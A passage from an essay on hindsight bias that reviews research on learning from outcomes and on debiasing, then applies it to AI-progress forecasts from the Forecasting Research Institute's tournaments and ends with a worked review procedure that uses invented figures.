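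These results refute the strong claim that people with hindsight bias can't learn from outcomes. On this account the bias is a side effect of learning, so the results don't show that the bias itself is useful. In both groups that learned, recalled estimates also stayed further from the truth than estimates for new foods, so participants probably weren't just making new estimates and may have kept some trace of their original answers.

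What people learn this way can last and affect what they do. Kreis cites research in which the improvement lasted for up to four months, even when people had forgotten the particular facts. In another set of experiments in the dissertation, people who saw how much water it takes to produce 25 foods later made better estimates for other foods and were better at picking foods that need little water.

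### Learning facts and learning about uncertainty

The conflicting findings are easier to reconcile if we separate learning facts from learning how uncertain one should have been. Kreis and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses that a jam doughnut contains 15 grams of sugar, learns that it contains 29 and remembers having guessed 25. She now knows that doughnuts are sweeter than she thought, and will probably make a better guess about a muffin. But because she remembers being wrong by 4 grams when she was wrong by 14, she is likely to underestimate how far off her muffin guess might be.

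The sugar and population experiments tested the first kind of learning. Participants gave a single number for each item and did not say how wrong it might be. The students in Biais and Weber's study had to judge how widely returns vary, which is closer to the second kind. People could therefore make better estimates after a surprise and still be too confident in them. Researchers could test this directly by asking participants for a range as well as an estimate, then checking whether those who misremembered their earlier errors most gave ranges that were too narrow for new items.

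The difference matters less when the next question is very like the last one. The amount of sugar in a doughnut hardly changes, so someone who has learned it can use it again. But a political or technological forecaster rarely faces the same question twice. She mainly carries over a sense of how reliable her methods are, and hindsight bias damages that sense.

### Which remedies work

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, as Fischhoff found. Kreis cites a 1996 study by Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell in which the bias persisted even after participants were fully informed about it and retook the test. Discrediting the answers participants were given can reduce the bias, but a forecaster can't do this when the outcome really happened.

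People show less hindsight bias when they explain how things could have turned out differently. In Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 work on scientific experiments, participants who had to consider how the opposite result could have come about saw the reported result as less certain, but some bias remained.

In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and three colleagues tested a similar method on neuropsychologists, who all read the same case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct and estimated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Others did the same but first wrote down one reason why each of the three diagnoses might be right. Fewer people in the second group showed the bias, though the method did not eliminate it.

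In a study using the Gurkha war, *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that asking people for ten alternatives instead of two can undo the benefit. In their second experiment, everyone listed five alternatives, but people who furrowed their brows while doing so, which makes a task feel harder, showed more bias. A reviewer should therefore ask for one or two plausible alternatives and stop before the task feels hard.

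These methods mainly address the feeling that the outcome was likely all along. A forecaster still needs a written record to know what she predicted, and even that record won't stop her from thinking she should have known better. None of these experiments tested whether people made better forecasts afterwards, so even a method that corrects the bias may not improve forecasting.

### What AI forecasters did after their misses

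The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a good test case because it recorded the forecasts of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts before AI improved so quickly. Both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The experts gave the actual QuALITY result a probability of 43.5%, and the superforecasters gave it 20.1%. The experts gave an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Across all four results, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

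Few people would guess those figures today. If a superforecaster's memory followed the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to events that happened, she would remember a forecast of 9.7% as about 58%. She would then seem to have done slightly better than a coin toss, when she actually has a large error to explain.

The record also helps rule out some explanations. Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about several climate technologies, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air. A forecaster who looked only at the AI questions might decide that she underestimates technology in general and should raise all her forecasts, but that would have made her climate forecasts worse.

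Members of the institute's later panel, LEAP, did revise their timelines, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In the April–May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates use a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

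LEAP's superforecasters seem to expect AGI earlier than their counterparts would have in 2022. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. If LEAP's superforecasters also think AGI has about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, their median date of 2047 implies about a 40% chance by that year. But the two surveys asked different questions and didn't have the same members, so we can't tell from them how far any individual's forecast moved.

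A revised date also doesn't show that someone has learned the right lesson. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Experts may have moved their dates too little, or they may believe that benchmark scores are weak evidence about AGI as the panel defines it. The second view is reasonable, but if an expert held it in 2022, her written reasons from then should include it.

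The institute could check whether members also learned about uncertainty by comparing the range of dates or scores each considered likely before and after a large miss. A member who changes her best guess but keeps the same narrow range has learned about AI but not much about her own forecasting. Steinhardt's second set of predictions suggests that forecasters can improve after a miss, but one good year is weak evidence.

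### A short review procedure

A forecaster can apply these findings in a review that takes less than an hour. The example below uses invented figures and a forecast she made in 2022 about an AI winning a gold medal at the Olympiad.

1. **Read the old forecast.** She first writes down the probability she remembers giving, which is 35%, and then opens the record. It says 10%. The 25-point gap tells her how far to trust her memory of forecasts she never wrote down.
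2. **Score it.** The event happened, so her Brier score is 0.81, not the 0.42 she would have calculated from memory. One such miss proves little, so she also looks up every other forecast of about 10% whose deadline has passed. There are 20 in all, and six of the events happened. If 10% had been right and the events were independent, six or more would have happened only about 1% of the time.
3. **Name the failed assumption.** Her notes from 2022 say that AI would need a completely new method to write long proofs. She compares this with how the successful systems worked, and decides that she underestimated what further training could do. She also writes down one way the result could have been different. Google's system scored 35 points, exactly the minimum for gold, so losing a single point would have meant silver. She was badly wrong about the system's ability, but the medal itself wasn't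 certain.
4. **Change a current forecast.** She searches her open forecasts for others that rely on the same assumption. One gives a 15% chance that AI will reach another milestone in mathematics by 2028, and she raises it to 30%. She records the reason and keeps the old figure beside the new one.

If only two of the 20 events had happened, she would have had no evidence of a general fault and could have stopped after the second step.

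Nobody has shown that this procedure improves forecasts, but she can test it on herself. Once the deadlines have passed, she can score the old and new figures for every forecast she changed. If the new figures don't score better over a few dozen unrelated questions, her reviews are probably giving her convincing explanations of the past without improving her predictions.
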